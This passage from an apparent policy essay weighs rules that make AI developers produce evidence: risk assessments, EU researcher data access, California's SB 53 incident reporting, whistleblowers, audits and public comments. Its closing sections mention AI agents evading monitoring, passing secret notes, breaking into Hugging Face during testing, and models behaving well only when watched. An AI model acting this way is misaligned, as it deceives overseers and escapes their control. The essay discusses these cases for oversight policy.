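| Show how they manage danger | Internal risk assessments; independent assessments; plans to reduce risk; security measures; shutdown procedures |
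| Follow systems in use | Monitoring after release; incident reports; labels on AI-generated content |
| Make the records count | Access for the public and authorities; comparison of developers' records in court; whistleblower protection |

Most of the goals require documents, partly because companies have a reason not to write dangers down. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning businesses that an engineer's email about a design flaw could help a plaintiff. If the law requires a risk assessment, leaving a danger out of it also becomes a legal risk. Courts could then compare developers' safety work, which would give each developer a reason to match the most careful one.

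By their count in February 2025, the European Union (EU) fully met nine of the 15 goals. The UK and the United States each met one, by setting up an AI institute. No country they examined let courts compare developers' records in this way. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act have since added some of the missing duties.

### How far the two sides now agree

Much the same group that made the 2024 call returned to the subject in July 2025, now arguing that tobacco and fossil fuel companies had used demands for evidence to delay action. They said policymakers should speed up the production of evidence. They asked governments to encourage testing before release, require major companies to disclose their safety practices, and monitor harm after release. They also wanted legal protection for outside researchers, who often have to break a company's terms of service to test its safeguards.

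Nearly all of this overlaps with the 15 goals. The main remaining disagreement over process rules is how to decide which developers they cover. The group warns against relying entirely on training compute. Casper and colleagues agree that compute is a poor measure of danger, but think the error is acceptable in a reporting rule because a mistake usually causes only some unnecessary paperwork.

Neither side says how much evidence would justify banning a model, so they could support the same reporting law and still disagree about a law like SB 1047.

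Casper and colleagues also alleged conflicts of interest, saying that five of the 17 people who signed the 2024 call had undisclosed ties to for-profit companies. The five included a vice president of AI research at Meta and founders of companies such as Databricks and World Labs. In October 2024 the signatories added a note saying that several of them had unlisted affiliations, but did not name the companies. The 2025 article lists outside roles for about half of its 20 authors, including a part-time job at Meta and the executive chairmanship of Databricks.

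Such interests do not make the 2024 argument wrong, and several of the 2025 proposals would impose duties on the same kind of company. But a legislator reading an appeal for caution about regulation had good reason to ask who might benefit.

### Less proof when a company withholds data

Orben and Matias described how missing evidence and weak regulation reinforce each other. They want to lower the standard of proof for testing a remedy. At present, researchers often have to show that a product causes harm before they can test a safer version. Under their proposal, called "minimum viable evidence", a panel would decide how much evidence is enough to begin testing. The panel might be made up of affected people or members of the public, or it might be a "science court" of experts. The tests would run alongside research into the harm itself.

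According to the University of Cambridge, the panel would require less evidence if a company obstructed or failed to support independent research and was not open about its own safety tests. A low standard of evidence makes sense because an unnecessary test is usually a small burden.

Lowering the standard for secretive companies gives them a reason to share their data. Secrecy can also be evidence of harm. Suppose that 30 percent of products are harmful, and that companies withhold data on 80 percent of the harmful products and 40 percent of the harmless ones. The share of harmful products among those with withheld data is then:

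(0.30 × 0.80) ÷ (0.30 × 0.80 + 0.70 × 0.40) ≈ 46%

If companies withhold everything to protect privacy or trade secrets, their secrecy is not evidence about any particular product. But the lower standard still gives them a reason to cooperate.

Outsiders can test some remedies without a company's help, as Piccardi's team did with its browser extension on X. Minimum viable evidence is a standard for starting a test, so lawmakers would still need to decide what result would justify requiring the remedy.

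Consumer Reports, the magazine and testing organisation behind *Bad If True*, wants to build on this work with a public list of possible harms. People could report severe incidents before anyone had confirmed the cause, and each suspected harm would move up or down the list as evidence arrived. Chatbots and feeds behave differently for each user, so the list could alert researchers to harms that averages hide. It could not show how common a harm was, because publicity affects how many people report it.

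### Europe's experiment with access to data

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act is an early test of whether a law can make companies share evidence. It lets approved researchers request data from very large platforms and search engines to study systemic risks in the EU, according to the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025). The European Commission (2025) published the detailed rules for access to internal data in July 2025, and researchers could apply from late October.

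By 19 May 2026, national regulators had received 49 applications, mostly for social media data, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Some concerned AI features on the platforms. The Act had been law for more than three years, but a Commission official said that no researcher had yet obtained access (Brandstätter, 2026, *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*).

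*If at first you don't succeed* (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026) describes how a request for data can fail. Their team applied on the first day for TikTok data on paid political content around Romania's 2024 presidential election. About 80 working days later, the Irish regulator rejected the request because it failed five of seven criteria. The team members worked full time at universities, but they had not proved that they qualified as researchers because their documents were in the wrong language. The regulator also wanted more information about their data security, choice of data, publication plans and independence from commercial interests.

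Goanta and Iamnitchi accept much of the blame and still call Article 40 a great tool. They had applied before much of the official guidance appeared, and they agree that such sensitive data needs strict safeguards. But two members of the team had taken part in a pilot project on how Article 40 should work, so researchers with less preparation and no university lawyers would probably find applying harder. Ireland also does most of the work of assessing requests, since most of the largest platforms have their European base there.

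One rejection and seven months of applications are not enough to show that the system has failed. The European Commission has already enforced a separate duty to give researchers public data, fining X and accepting commitments from AliExpress. But the early results show that a legal right to request data does not guarantee that researchers will get it. A similar law for AI could reduce the delay by requiring developers to keep standard datasets ready for approved researchers, so that each team would not have to justify every item from scratch.

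### Incident reports, whistleblowers and audits

Incident reports can be quicker because the company that sees the problem must send them without waiting for a request. California's SB 53, as enacted, gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. From 2027 the state must publish anonymized annual summaries. The public will not see the individual reports, so outside researchers may see that incidents are increasing without learning why.

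The definition of an incident matters as much as the deadline. In California, a loss of control qualifies if it causes death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to evade monitoring can qualify without hurting anyone, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The developer is the first to judge whether those two conditions are met.

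Whistleblowers can reveal what a company chose not to report or even to study. Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe allegations by four Meta employees that the company's lawyers advised researchers not to collect sensitive data about children using its virtual reality products. The employees also alleged that Meta had deleted evidence of harm. Meta replied that any deletions would have been to protect minors' privacy. A law requiring a company to hand over its research cannot produce research the company avoided doing, but an employee can report that researchers were told not to do it.

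SB 53 protects employees who disclose a serious danger, but only if their job is to assess or manage such risks. An engineer on another team who notices the same danger has to rely on more general whistleblower law. A disclosure is also not proof, since an employee may misunderstand a decision or see only one side of it.

Audits are meant to check a company's own account. Illinois added an audit law in 2026. The value of any such law depends on who chooses and pays the auditor, what the auditor may examine, and whether the company can prevent publication. OpenAI had to approve METR's review of GPT-5.6 Sol before the review was published, which shows why control over publication matters. If an auditor checks only whether a developer followed its own safety framework, a developer with a weak framework can still get a good report.

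### What companies tell regulators in public

American agencies already collect evidence by inviting public comments on proposed rules. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) examined 2,664 comments on 40 AI-related proposals and requests for information from ten federal agencies. They used language models to extract the cited sources, then compared comments of equal length.

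Civil society groups cited 2.3 times as many sources as businesses did, and universities 2.4 times as many. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses, which relied mostly on websites. The results give little support to the fear that companies overwhelm regulators with technical studies, at least through this channel.

Tran and colleagues go further, saying that the low citation rate conflicts with industry's calls for evidence-based policy. This is a fair criticism of a company that demands proof without supplying any, but counting citations does not measure the quality of evidence. A website may contain a detailed technical report. The study did not examine what each citation was meant to prove, and it could not show whether the citations influenced any regulator.

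Thirty-eight commenters, or 5 percent of those in the analysis, made 55 percent of all citations to a commenter's own organization. They included 13 civil society groups, ten businesses and nine universities, so heavy self-citation was not limited to industry. About 42 percent of cited research articles had not yet been peer reviewed, which suggests that regulators see new AI research early but often before other scientists have checked it.

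Comments mainly bring existing evidence to an agency's attention. A company can leave its most worrying test results out of a comment, while a mandatory risk assessment would require it to include them.

### Burden, drift and disclosure without action

Opponents say evidence-producing rules burden developers. Casper and colleagues answer that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already promised some of the most demanding measures, such as risk assessments. That reduces the added burden on those companies, but it also reduces how much new information the rules would produce. The greater gain might be that a company could no longer stop reporting when its results became embarrassing. The burden could be much heavier for a small developer without a legal department, which is a reason to exempt small companies unless their models are unusually capable.

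Article 40 shows that the burden can also fall on researchers and regulators. A law that sends thousands of pages of reports to an agency with five technical staff may produce little usable evidence. Legislators should therefore fund staff to read the reports and drop requirements for reports that nobody uses.

Reporting rules might also lead to heavier ones. Casper and colleagues reply that this would happen only if the information persuaded policymakers, and that a democratic society should not need protection from information about what it consumes. Their reply is convincing if the information is sound, but a count without a comparison group can mislead people. For example, readers could mistake OpenAI's estimate of 1.2 million users with signs of suicidal planning for a measure of harm. A good reporting rule would require the information needed to interpret the count, such as the total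 number of users and how the company detected the cases.

The opposite danger is that disclosure replaces action. Companies could publish long reports every year and point to them whenever anyone proposed a restriction. Governments could commission another study instead of acting. Casper and colleagues point to the same tactic in debates over tobacco and climate change.

Legislators can limit this danger by deciding beforehand how they will respond to the results, as they would under an if-then rule. Bommasani and colleagues proposed a similar "blueprint" in 2024 that would match capabilities or demonstrated harms with policy responses. A law could also set a date for deciding whether to tighten, keep or repeal its reporting rules. Without such commitments, people who want no restrictions and those who want many could both support more research indefinitely because each group expects the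 results to prove it right.

### What reporting can reveal about one-off harms

Under a reporting rule, a regulator can collect reports of precursor events from every developer, much as NASA collects pilots' reports of near misses, and see when several companies' failures share a cause. Before the first catastrophe, however, no reporting rule can show how often catastrophes happen.

That requires rules that cover near misses. The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, so it would not have met the part of California's definition that covers loss of control. The deception clause might have applied, depending on what the agents did to evade OpenAI's monitoring and how much that raised the risk of catastrophe. A broader rule could require a report whenever an agent escapes its test environment or communicates through a forbidden channel. OpenAI's agents had been passing secret notes for months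 before the attack, so such a rule might have given outsiders time to ask questions.

The rules would also have to cover models before release, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face were still in testing. Casper and colleagues want developers to register advanced systems whether or not they plan to offer them to the public. An annual report would often come too late, since a developer might train, use and replace a model between two reports.

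AI companies could report how often users seek dangerous help with biological attacks and how often safeguards fail to block it. These figures would add some evidence of real-world use to the results of laboratory trials, without waiting for an actual attempt, although many suspicious requests would come from students, researchers or people testing the safeguards. The figures would also exclude anyone who ran an open model on a private computer.

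Developers can report only what they notice, so if a model behaves well whenever it detects monitoring, its developer may honestly report no incidents.
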